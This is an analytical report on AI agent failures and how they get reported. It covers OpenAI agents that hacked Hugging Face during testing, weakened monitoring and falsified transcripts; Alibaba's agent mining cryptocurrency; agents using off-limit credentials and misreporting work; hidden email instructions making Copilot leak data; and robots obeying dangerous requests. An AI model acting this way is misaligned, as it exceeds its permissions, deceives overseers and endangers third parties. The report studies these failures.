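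METR's investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. The roughly 1,300 transcripts they had were so long that they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed without a note. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the messages that agents wrote in the transcripts leave little doubt about the main events.

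In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, at least seven weeks before the company understood what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool also raised an alert on 27 June. An ordinary office that runs agents on its accounts will have fewer specialists and usually no access to the agents' full reasoning, so it could easily take longer to understand what its agents were doing.

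### Persistent, confused or misaligned?

Transformer calls the agents' break-in at Hugging Face a textbook case of misalignment. It disagrees with some observers' view that the agents were just trying very hard, like a student who would do anything to pass an exam. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, told Scientific American that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task.

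Persistence helps explain the attack, because 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no model had ever solved. But a persistent agent that competently pursues a passing mark by means its developer would forbid still fits the definition of misalignment. OpenAI is now training its models to say that a task is broken or to stop safely, which would give them a safe state for work they cannot finish. Persistence is a more persuasive explanation for the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

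The best evidence that some of this is misalignment comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), an experiment that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in July 2026. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, a grader scores its work and the score determines the reward. The model might learn to do what its users want or what the grader rewards, and it is hard to tell which when both lead to the same behavior. To separate them, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another, then tested which it chose. Later versions more often chose the behavior they had been taught the grader would reward.

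That is what one would expect if training had taught the model to seek reward for its own sake. Confusion about the task probably doesn't explain it, because the researchers had told the model what each party wanted. But this was a single run of an older model, and commercial models do get safety training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a theoretical reason to expect the effect elsewhere. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work in every environment, such as working out what the grader wants, over strategies that help only in some, such as writing good code.

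OpenAI found something similar in the history of the model behind most of the attack. Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and the training then reinforced it. METR had already reported in 2025 that models in its tests knew their cheating went against what users wanted. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat 12.6% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%. In at least half of its attempts, Sol had noticed the rule it was breaking.

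Misunderstanding is a better explanation for other cases. In one of the institute's hacking exercises, the instructions listed the simulated networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. The agents had live internet access. OpenAI reports 19 events from this exercise, two of them involving its own model. The institute meant to authorise attacks only on the simulated networks, but an agent could have assumed that it was allowed to attack any system not listed as off limits. A human contractor might have made the same mistake, although most would have asked first.

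The third explanation is that people gave the agents too much access. OpenAI ran the July tests without many of the protections that its customers get. When it later repeated such tests with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. How a model is deployed can matter far more than the model itself, but the July tests also show what the models tended to do without those protections.

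Limiting an agent's permissions can reduce the damage it does, but some agents respond by looking for more access. Kaya and colleagues compared default access on eight database systems with the minimum an application needs. Minimum access reduced data loss on six of the systems, though the reduction was clear on only two. The researchers had also left in a table a password that gave more access. In 24 of 4,032 trials, an agent found and used it, mostly after the database had refused a request. One small model did so in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the password.

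None of this amounts to scheming, in which a model pretends to follow its instructions while secretly pursuing another goal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Fortune (2026) in July that he saw no sign of it at Hugging Face. METR later found that agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts and that about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified passages, which complicates his view. But the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

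### What the collections can show

Kumar and colleagues' registry contains 487 records of agent-related events made public between 2022 and September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates. Each record must have a source and a supporting quotation, and is labelled to show whether the harm was realised. In 336 records a generative AI system took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involved realised harm.

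That 24% mostly reflects who publishes and is not a failure rate. Security researchers and companies supplied 285 of the 487 records by reporting weaknesses or demonstrating attacks. Only 5 of those 285 involved realised harm, compared with 87 of the 92 failures that happened without an attacker. The share among the 336 records rises from 24% to 31% without the largest single source, and to 40% without the ten largest. Kumar and colleagues' employer also sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose.

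The registry also includes 44 records of self-driving cars and other physical machines without generative AI, and 43 of them involved realised harm. Researchers can demonstrate and publish a weakness in an email assistant without harming anyone, while a machine tends to enter the registry after an accident, so these records don't show that machines are four times as harmful as software agents. Comparisons between countries should count only realised harms. Otherwise, failures that hurt nobody will inflate the total for a country that mostly uses software agents.

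Wang and colleagues selected 695 incidents from 3,754 entries in two public databases. In each, a deployed agent failed in its dealings with people. They define agents broadly, so the incidents involve companion chatbots and Tesla's Autopilot as well as coding agents. They sorted the incidents into 12 failure modes and found all 12 both when users took part in each step and when the agent led the work. Greater autonomy did change the form of the failures. When agents led, harm more often reached people who had never used them, or involved actions that no one could undo.

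A third collection, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring exposure. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, mostly between 2024 and April 2026. An AI model searched the logs for moments when a developer pushed back, and a second pass removed claims the log did not support. That left 16,118 episodes, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. Tang and colleagues call all the episodes "misalignment", but many were ordinary mistakes. An episode could take more than one form.

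| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Change in share over time |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% | Rising |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | Unclear |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | Rising |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | Falling |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 12% | Falling |
| Went beyond the request | 10% | Falling |
| Ran a command wrongly | 3% | Unclear |

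These trends suggest that different failures dominate at different stages. As the overall failure rate fell, the mix shifted from faulty code and wrong diagnoses toward broken instructions and false reports. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code more than obedience or honest reporting because computers can test code automatically. Part of the shift may also come from the growing use of command-line agents, which break instructions more often than agents built into code editors. Within each type of agent, the rise in broken instructions remains, but the rise in false reports is no longer statistically clear.

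In about 90% of the episodes, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust. Eleven caused damage that was hard to reverse, or roughly one in every 1,900 sessions. At that rate, a company running 100,000 sessions a day would have more than 50 such cases daily. The estimate is rough because there were so few cases, and the AI model that rated the damage agreed with human experts only 64% of the time. The developers in this sample were also reading along and correcting the agent, which people will do less as they hand over longer tasks.

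Desk-based analysis can also end in physical harm. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to analyse intelligence, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. But the Pentagon had released no findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know whether Claude had played any part. The role of AI in the strike is unsettled. Even if AI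 did contribute, anyone who sorted failures by type of machine would probably list the deaths under missiles.

### Looking for the same failures in China

An early case of a misbehaving software agent came from the Chinese company Alibaba, which counts against the prediction that national priorities would make such failures visible in the United States well before China. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how Alibaba researchers trained an agent called ROME to do software tasks. The company's firewall reported security violations from the training servers, and the team first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. But the alerts coincided with the agent's tool use. The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and diverted some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency, neither of which its tasks required.

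Alibaba's team reported the agent's cryptocurrency mining in December 2025, more than six months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and treated it as a side effect of reinforcement learning. Mining would not have raised the agent's score on a software task, so reward-seeking is not an obvious explanation. The published account also doesn't show the agent recognising a limit and then crossing it. The case therefore belongs in the undetermined category, though mining takes several steps and is hard to do by accident.

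The cases at Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic came mostly from training, testing or internal use. They arose because developers spent time running capable agents with tools. Companies in both China and the United States do a great deal of this, and a government plan to put AI into factories would hardly change how much they do. National deployment is more relevant to failures like the one at Replit, which require an agent with access to a customer's live database.

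Published cases still come mostly from American developers. OpenAI alone has disclosed 19, and ROME is the only well-documented Chinese case of its kind. But Kumar and colleagues searched in English and did not record the country of each event, so their registry can't be used to estimate how many Chinese cases are missing.

It is also unclear whether a software agent's failure should be counted in the developer's country or in the country where it happened. Kiro is an American product, but the outage was in China. An agent from OpenAI, also an American company, breached a data portal of Australia's public health insurance system in June 2026, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A country could therefore be among the first harmed by an office agent even if it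 used none itself.

Agents on Chinese phones would be a better test of whether everyday use matters. They already order food and book travel for ordinary customers, so unwanted purchases like the journalist's eggs should be among the first agent failures that people in China notice. If such complaints are common there, China's emphasis on robots has done little to delay them.

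## How much of the pattern comes from reporting?

Reporting probably explains much of the American lead in recorded AI failures. American law requires driverless-car companies to report many of their crashes, and Mengesha and colleagues found 1,021 such reports for 2025 alone. Volunteers had gathered only 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database since it began, and those covered all kinds of AI. Most of the crashes only damaged property, so few would have been publicly recorded without the legal requirement.

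### From event to record

If a company's AI agent changes a price in a spreadsheet and a customer pays too little, the company can keep the mistake out of every public database by saying nothing, and it usually has good reasons to. But when a driverless taxi blocks a junction, the people stuck behind it can film it and post the video, whether or not the company wants them to.

Mengesha and colleagues describe which incidents are likely to reach a database. The most likely are sudden, dramatic, obviously caused by AI, and harmful to articulate English-speaking consumers. Their examples include an American chatbot's shocking reply that goes viral and a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. Biased algorithms that come to light through lawsuits have a moderate chance of being recorded. The least likely are slow, diffuse harms to people with little influence, such as those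 from a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises certain postcodes until the lender replaces it. These profiles are the researchers' judgement, and nobody has measured the probabilities.

Failures of robotaxis and public chatbots are likely to be reported because both deal with the public. Factory robots and companies' internal agents work where only the employer and its staff can see them, so their failures are probably among the least likely to be reported. Whether a system works in public may therefore affect reporting more than whether it is a machine or office software. Public records will tend to omit failures of China's factory robots and American companies' internal agents, while robotaxis and public chatbots will be prominent in both countries' records.

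### Who has to report, and to whom

The main sources differ in who reports and whether the law requires them to. One is AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies that anyone can contribute to.

| Source | Who reports | Legal duty | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers, mostly using news articles | None | Failures outside the English-language press |
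| AIAAIC | Anyone, subject to review | None | Much the same |
| OECD monitor | Software that searches the news | None | Failures that never became news |
| US crash reports | Named vehicle makers and operators | Yes | Failures without a crash |
| US workplace-injury files | Employers | Yes, for serious injuries | Whether AI controlled the machine |
| US securities filings | Listed companies | Yes, for risks that matter to investors | Harms that cost the company little |
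| China's cybersecurity reports | Network operators | Yes, above a threshold | Smaller failures |

The strictest reporting rules cover American driverless cars. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, first issued in 2021, companies must report a crash if the system was in use in the 30 seconds before it and the crash injured somebody or caused property damage above a set amount. The threshold is higher for driver assistance. Since June 2025, companies must report those crashes only if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or the car hit a person such as a pedestrian or cyclist. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticised the government for relaxing the rules, which had also covered crashes that left the car needing a tow. Companies would therefore report more crashes for driverless cars even if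 the two kinds of system crashed equally often.

A company also has to know about a crash before it can report it. NHTSA warns that a maker whose cars transmit crash data may report more crashes than one that has to wait for owners to complain. Companies can ask the agency to withhold from the public the description of a crash, the software version, and whether the car was in conditions it was designed for. Outsiders need these details to tell a software fault from another driver's mistake.

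The order covers crashes, so a taxi that merely stops in front of an ambulance might not appear in the files. The agency's head still said in July 2026 that companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Firefighters and ambulance crews see these failures directly and have good reason to complain about them.

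American employers must report a workplace death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation or hospital admission within 24, whatever caused the injury. The reports therefore include robot accidents that nobody thinks of as AI failures, but employers don't have to say whether a learned model was controlling the robot.

Few laws require companies to report AI failures as such. Mengesha and colleagues describe European Union rules that require reports for high-risk systems and the most powerful general models, but the authorities that receive these reports don't have to publish them. California's law applies to a handful of leading developers and covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. New York's similar law takes effect in 2027. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific reports.

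The closest Chinese equivalent for software failures is a set of cybersecurity rules that took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to every network operator in China, including foreign companies, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). A company has four hours to report a serious incident to the provincial cyberspace authority, according to Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* says that a full report must follow within 72 hours, and an analysis within 30 days of the incident's resolution. The article's examples of serious incidents are a leak of personal data on at least a million people and direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

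An agent that wiped a small company's database would probably fall below that threshold, and separate workplace-safety rules cover a robot that injures a worker. Because the reports go to officials, the Chinese government may know of large failures that never enter a public database. Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* says the deadline will probably run from when the operator learns of the incident. As with American crash reports, companies must report the failures they know about, but the requirement does little to help them notice failures.

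### What companies tell investors

Company filings under American securities law are a rare record of what companies disclose about their own AI. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that the companies involved made before and after each one. In half the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after the incident. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, or fewer than 2%.

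Disclosure also varied with the kind of failure and the company. Filings covered the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and breakdowns, but only 2% of broad social harms, such as disinformation. Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, compared with 44% at Alphabet. Companies that built the AI system had disclosed it in 58% of cases, compared with 24% for companies that only used another company's system, as a bank does when it buys an agent to handle its accounts. The office failures expected from heavy use of agents would therefore be among the least likely to appear in filings.

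These filings could easily mislead readers about which failures came first. Between 2016 and 2019, companies disclosed the type of risk behind 36 system failures, all of which involved Tesla. The researchers found another 56 system failures in the same years for which no company had disclosed the type of risk, so an investor who relied on the filings might have wrongly concluded that American AI failed only in cars. From 2024 to 2026, the filings covered 307 system failures, of which 165 involved Alphabet and 56 involved Tesla. Software failures may well have become more common, but companies also wrote much more about AI risks after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

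### Why nearly half of recorded incidents are American

The AIAAIC repository held 905 incidents on 5 May 2024. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that 46.9% were linked to the United States, 6.5% to the United Kingdom and 5.9% to China. The United Kingdom had slightly more recorded incidents than China, which has about 20 times as many people.

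Based on Microsoft's estimates of AI users in November 2025, the United States had about 7 recorded incidents per million users and China had about 0.4. The comparison is rough because the user figures are later than the incident figures, but AI is very unlikely to be 20 times as dangerous for American users as for Chinese users.

Much of the gap probably comes from who collects the incidents and what they read. AIAAIC doesn't publish details of its contributors, but the AI Incident Database does, and Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of its incidents. The eight news sites that supplied the most reports, led by the *Guardian*, all publish in English. Some volunteers use translation software to find cases in other languages, but regular *Guardian* readers will still come across more American failures than Chinese ones.

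AIAAIC's country label is also ambiguous, because it can mean where an incident originated or where it had its main effect. The outage that Amazon's agent Kiro caused in mainland China could count as American or Chinese. Media, entertainment, sport and the arts accounted for 21.3% of the incidents and the car industry for 9.5%, while Agarwal and Nene note that critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, is underrepresented. They accept that incidents there may really be less frequent, but a collection that depends on the news can't show whether they are.

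The OECD's monitor relies less on individual volunteers. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out the incidents and hazards. The system describes each one using articles from outlets that rank highly in their own countries, which should reduce the English-language bias. The monitor still can't find a failure that no journalist covered. Chinese officials can also restrict what the press reports, although Chinese media did cover the Wuhan robotaxi outage in detail.

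Automated monitoring can also make one failure look like several, because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. Later articles, such as those about a lawsuit or an anniversary, are likely to become separate entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

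Dividing incidents by the amount of AI news doesn't correct for reporting, because news coverage measures attention and is a poor substitute for exposure to AI. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), an OECD presentation, reports that incidents have stayed stable as a share of AI-related events in the news, while the OECD monitor's website says the share has fallen. The share could stay stable or fall even as AI became more dangerous, if coverage of other AI topics, such as share prices and new models, grew fast enough.

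### What an agent leaves behind

Car crashes leave physical evidence and often a police report. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights* that transport accidents are unusual in the AI Incident Database because regulators often publish investigations of them. One earlier researcher used such reports and press coverage to identify 24 sources of risk behind the first death of a pedestrian hit by an autonomous vehicle. Most other entries rely on news articles, which rarely contain enough technical detail to explain a failure. Only 48 of the database's 962 incidents had an official response on file.

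The only visible sign of an agent's failure may be a missing file. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists what an investigator would need to explain such a failure. Activity logs contain the instructions the agent received, the web pages or documents it read, its written reasoning and its actions. System records show which version of the model was running and whether the developer had recently changed it. Information about the agent's tools shows what each tool allowed the agent to do and how the agent got access to it.

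The deletion of PocketOS's database shows why all three matter. The agent had used an access token from an unrelated file. Its written reasoning might show whether it recognised that the token was off limits, although such reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove the model. Records of the token's permissions would show why the agent could use it to delete a live database, and a list of recent changes might show whether an update had made the agent bolder. The user has some of this information, but the developer usually has the rest.

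These records can also disappear. When *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* came out in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage entirely. OpenAI took about three months to discover that a model had spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. A company that kept logs for only 30 days and took as long to notice a similar payment might never find out what happened.

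Even a well-publicised digital failure can remain unexplained. In 2025, security researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that the public notices did not explain why Copilot had complied. It may have failed to recognise the instructions as hostile, which would clearly be an accident, or recognised them and obeyed anyway, which would be much closer to misalignment.

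Visible machine failures can also go unexplained. People on the road could see the stopped taxis in Wuhan, but Baidu had still not disclosed the cause in September. Bystanders can establish that a machine failed, and sometimes when, but they can't check its logs for the cause.

Insurance claims may not reveal the AI failures that companies keep quiet about. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that most insurance against AI agents' mistakes is part of ordinary cyber and liability policies that don't mention AI, so an insurer may pay for an agent's mistake and record it as professional negligence. The report calls for mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation.

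### Do American laboratories simply look harder?

OpenAI's public list of misbehaving agents is good evidence that more failures can become visible without any change in the agents. Most of its 19 entries date from May or June, but hardly any were public at the end of June. The rest became public only after the break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI searched its records and published what it found.

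The search mattered as much as the decision to publish, because OpenAI had not known about most of these cases. A laboratory may publish no cases because it never looked for them, rather than because it is hiding them, so the shortage of published Chinese cases is hard to interpret. Alibaba's account of its agent ROME shows that such failures happen in Chinese laboratories, but not how many others go unnoticed.

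A modest difference in reporting could explain the gap. If Chinese developers' agents misbehaved a third as often in total as OpenAI's, about six comparable cases would have occurred, and one would become public if the chance of discovery and publication were a sixth of OpenAI's. These figures are invented, but nothing in the public record rules them out. Chinese laboratories may also have fewer such failures, perhaps because they run fewer agents with broad internet access.

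American openness has limits too. OpenAI started its list only after an attack on another company, which OpenAI could hardly have kept secret, and California's reporting law doesn't require publication. The two companies that have published most, OpenAI and Anthropic, also build the models, so they have the logs and the specialists to read them. Ordinary American businesses that use agents publish far less. The laboratories' openness therefore makes agent failures seem concentrated in the United States, but it reveals little about how agents fail in those businesses.

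Outside testers could partly separate differences in how models behave from differences in what gets reported. Chinese developers often release models that anyone can download, so a tester could give Chinese and American models the same tasks, tools and permissions and publish every result. This would show how the models tend to fail under equal scrutiny, but not how often those failures harm people in daily use.

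### Which comparisons are sound?

The safest comparison tracks one type of failure over time, under the same reporting requirement, alongside a measure of use. Data on American driverless cars come close to this. Mengesha and colleagues found that reported incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while miles driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

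Even this comparison is flawed, because NHTSA changed its reporting rules in June 2025. It added a property-damage threshold for less severe driverless crashes and reduced duplicate reports from different companies. At the 2024 rate, 187 million miles would have produced about 1,760 reports. The new rules alone could explain the fall only if they removed about 740 reports in little more than half a year. That seems unlikely, so driverless cars probably did become safer per mile, though perhaps by less than the figures suggest. The researchers put the probability of an improvement at 91%, but they allowed for only about 10% uncertainty in the crash counts, which looks too small.

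The mileage is uncertain too, because the researchers had to extrapolate it from Waymo's figures using two estimates of the company's market share, 49% and 68%. The higher share gives a total of only about 137 million driverless miles in 2025 and a rate of about 7.5 incidents per million miles, which is still lower than in 2024. The comparison is more convincing because the rate falls under both estimates.

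Comparisons between countries work best for failures that are hard to hide, such as mass stoppages on public roads. Dividing the number of stoppages by miles driven would give a reasonable comparison once there have been enough of them. Deaths are also harder to conceal than minor injuries, but a country may record a death without recognising that AI was involved. The first deaths linked to Tesla's Autopilot became public in the opposite order from the crashes, so the date of the first news report is a poor guide to the date of the first failure.

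Researchers could also compare records from a company that runs the same system in two countries, such as Baidu, which is now testing its taxis in London. If minor failures of the same software appeared much more often per mile in British records than in Chinese ones, even after researchers allowed for differences in roads and safety drivers, different reporting would be a likely explanation.

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many failures are missing by comparing two lists. Epidemiologists call this capture-recapture:

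estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both lists

If one list has 100 failures, another has 80 and 40 appear on both, the estimated total is 200. This estimate is reliable only if appearing on one list doesn't make a failure more likely to appear on the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor don't meet this condition because both depend on the news, so combining them would give too low a total. Hospital records and company repair logs would be a better pair for robot injuries.

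Raw incident counts don't allow a sound comparison between countries, or even between car crashes and agent failures within the United States, where the law requires reports of the crashes but mostly not of the agent failures. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The public evidence on failures of factory robots in China and office agents in the United States probably leaves a range wider than that.

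## Does the same model behave differently when it controls a robot?

Leading language models refuse most dangerous requests in chat but attempt most of the same requests when they control a robot. In the most direct comparison, the refusal rate fell from 73% in chat to 19% on a simulated robot arm, and was nearly the same on a real arm. Such experiments avoid the reporting problem because researchers record every trial, including those where nothing goes wrong. But researchers choose the situations, often to provoke failures, so their figures don't show how often robots fail in everyday use.

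### From words to motors

A language model can control a robot by acting as a planner. It receives an instruction, and sometimes a camera image, and chooses from a list of ready-made skills, such as turning left or walking forward one metre. Other software converts each skill into motor commands. *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant design in current robots. The planner often runs in the cloud because it needs a lot of computing power, while smaller, faster models handle the movement.

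A language model can also be part of a vision-language-action model, which produces the robot's movements directly instead of choosing from a list of skills. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from images and text, then train it on recorded demonstrations. The model may therefore have learned from text that knives are dangerous to babies, but from the demonstrations only how to pick things up and hand them over.

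This distinction is less clear for the newest general-purpose models, which can process camera images and output positions for a robot's gripper without any training for the task.

When a planner controls the robot, a request keeps its meaning only if:

what the person meant = what the planner understood = what the movement software did

An error can occur when the planner interprets the person's request or when the movement software interprets the planner's output. An investigator can often tell where the error occurred by comparing that written output with the request and the movement. A vision-language-action model may leave no written plan, which makes it harder to tell whether it misinterpreted the request or moved the robot incorrectly.

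### The same request in chat and on a robot arm

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, set up five scenes for a two-armed robot and built a matching simulation. One instruction is openly violent, though its target is a baby doll. The other four sound ordinary but are dangerous, such as heating a pressurised can or mixing two cleaning products that are unsafe together. The researchers gave the same tasks to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and changed only how each model responded or acted.

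| What the model had to do | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| Explain the task to a user in chat | 73% |
| Write a plan, having been told that it controls a robot | 84% |
| Write a program that moves the robot, without camera images | 25% |
| Move the grippers, using camera images | 19% |
| Move the grippers, with a list naming the objects | 18% |
| Move the joints, using camera images | 19% |

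These figures come from text tests and the simulation. On the real robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials in which they were given control of the grippers. Three of the six were also given control of the joints in 252 further trials and refused 41% of those, compared with 31% in simulation.

When asked only for a written plan, models refused more often if they were told that they controlled a robot. They refused far less often once they could move the robot. Missing information doesn't explain the drop. For three of the hazards, the models refused 172 of 210 requests for a written plan but none of the robot trials in which they had the same list of objects.

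The difference was greatest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused every chat request but none of its trials on the real robot. GPT-6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, refused 76% of chat requests and also refused none of its trials on the real robot.

Models refused more often with the doll than with the more realistic dangers. On the real robot, models moving the grippers refused in 70 of 118 trials with the doll, 8 of 254 with the pressurised can or a battery pack, and none of 120 with a toaster. In about half of the doll refusals that came before any movement, the model's reason was that the doll might be a real infant. Anthropic's two models had answered every chat request about the doll, reasonably, since stabbing a doll hurts nobody.

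Sun and colleagues call the overall result a failure of alignment to generalise. That description fits GPT-5.6 Sol, which was given the same list of objects in both settings but refused to stab the doll in every text sample and attempted to stab it in every simulated trial. In most of the other cases, the robot followed the user's literal request, and the model showed no sign that it had foreseen the danger. Those cases are closer to accidents than to misalignment, because the model didn't knowingly go against anyone's wishes.

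Each task had only one wording, and an AI model judged the simulated trials. Models may also behave more cautiously when they suspect they are being tested, so refusals could be even rarer outside the laboratory. These limitations are unlikely to account for a gap of more than 50 percentage points, but the gap could easily differ for other requests.

### Recognising a hazard and dealing with it

A model can also recognise a danger when asked about it but ignore it while working. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) placed hazards in simulated kitchens, such as a phone in a sink that a robot was about to use. One copy of each model judged whether the scene was dangerous. Another chose the robot's next action and passed only if it removed the hazard before carrying on.

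The best of the 11 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified 92.5% of hazards and dealt with 60.1% when it had a written description of the scene. From images alone, it identified 52.5% and dealt with 33.1%. The researchers tested this model on only 100 examples because of the cost.

Some other models had a wider gap. Qwen 3 VL 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, identified 57.2% of the hazards from descriptions but dealt with only 19.7%. It could plan well enough, choosing the expected next action in 80.7% of the steps without a hazard. It mostly seems to have prioritized the chore over the hazard. When the researchers passed the judging copy's verdict to the copy choosing actions, it dealt with 32.5% of the hazards.

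The recognition scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because nearly all the models also reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had placed none. The owner of a kitchen robot that gave so many false alarms would soon switch the warnings off. The test of actions was also simplified, with pre-rendered scenes, a correct history of earlier actions and only one accepted remedy for each hazard. All the models are older than those in Sun and colleagues' study.

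Vision-language-action models have a related problem. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks, one safe and one dangerous, that need nearly the same movement, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. They trained four models only on demonstrations of the safe tasks. As the models got better at these, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. The same pattern appeared on a physical robot arm.

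An unskilled robot can look safe because it drops things. To separate caution from clumsiness, Chen and colleagues recorded whether the robot approached the object, whether it reached a point where harm was nearly unavoidable, and whether it completed the task. A robot that carried a phone almost to a hot cooktop and then dropped it would count as a near miss rather than a refusal.

Roughly speaking:

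dangerous requests completed = share the robot accepts × share it is able to carry out

In a hypothetical example, a robot accepts 80% of dangerous requests and has the skill to finish 30% of those, so it completes 24% of all dangerous requests. If it improves until it can finish 90% of the requests it accepts, but its judgement stays the same, it completes 72%. More skilled robots could therefore cause new kinds of accident even as they drop fewer parts.

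Chen and colleagues also tried two remedies. A separate model that could veto the robots' actions had its own blind spots. Training on demonstrations of refusal taught the robots to rely on superficial cues, which failed when safe and dangerous scenes looked or sounded alike.

### Movements nobody asked for

Huang and colleagues looked for harmless remarks that would make a robot move without being told to. They tested four commercial robots from the Chinese companies Unitree, AgiBot and Booster. Their software generated inputs, monitored the robot's response and tested more of the kinds that made the robot move. In 133,400 runs, they found 1,388 inputs for which the robot's action did not match what the user meant.

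They also refitted two Unitree robots with Gemini Robotics ER 2, a planner from Google. The table lists these separately from the robots running their makers' own software.

| What went wrong | Makers' own software | Google's planner |
|---|---|---|
| The planner added a goal of its own | 664 | 576 |
| The planner misread the words as a command | 34 | 36 |
| The movement software misread the planner | 32 | 46 |

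In a typical case, someone mentioned a street and the planner inferred that the robot should walk there. A remark about music could set off a dance. Huang and colleagues call all of these cases misalignment, but most look like accidents in which the planner misunderstood what the person wanted.

The movement software caused fewer mismatches, but some were alarming. One user asked a Unitree humanoid to write code that would only print some text but contained the name of a punching movement. The planner correctly wrote the code, but the movement software found the name in the reply and made the robot throw a punch. The researchers examined this software and found that it could rely on matching patterns in text, which doesn't distinguish an order from an example.

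This weakness can also defeat safety checks. Unitree's Go2 robot normally asks for confirmation before it leaps forward, because it might hit someone. If the planner doesn't detect that a conversation could lead to a leap, it doesn't ask. Even a planner that refuses every dangerous order would be unsafe with movement software that acts on words the planner didn't issue as orders.

The number of mismatches also depended on the robot's personality. Booster's K1 offers several characters, and with the same 19 available movements, one character produced no mismatches and another produced 140. A software update that changed only the way a robot talks could therefore change how often it moves unexpectedly. If every robot of one model received that update, the resulting failures would be common-cause failures.

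The 1,388 cases can't be used to estimate an everyday accident rate, because the software was searching for failures. Many of the triggers were also unreliable. In a follow-up test of ten of the triggers on Unitree's G1 humanoid, repeating the exact words produced the same movement 72% of the time, and a paraphrase did so 50% of the time.

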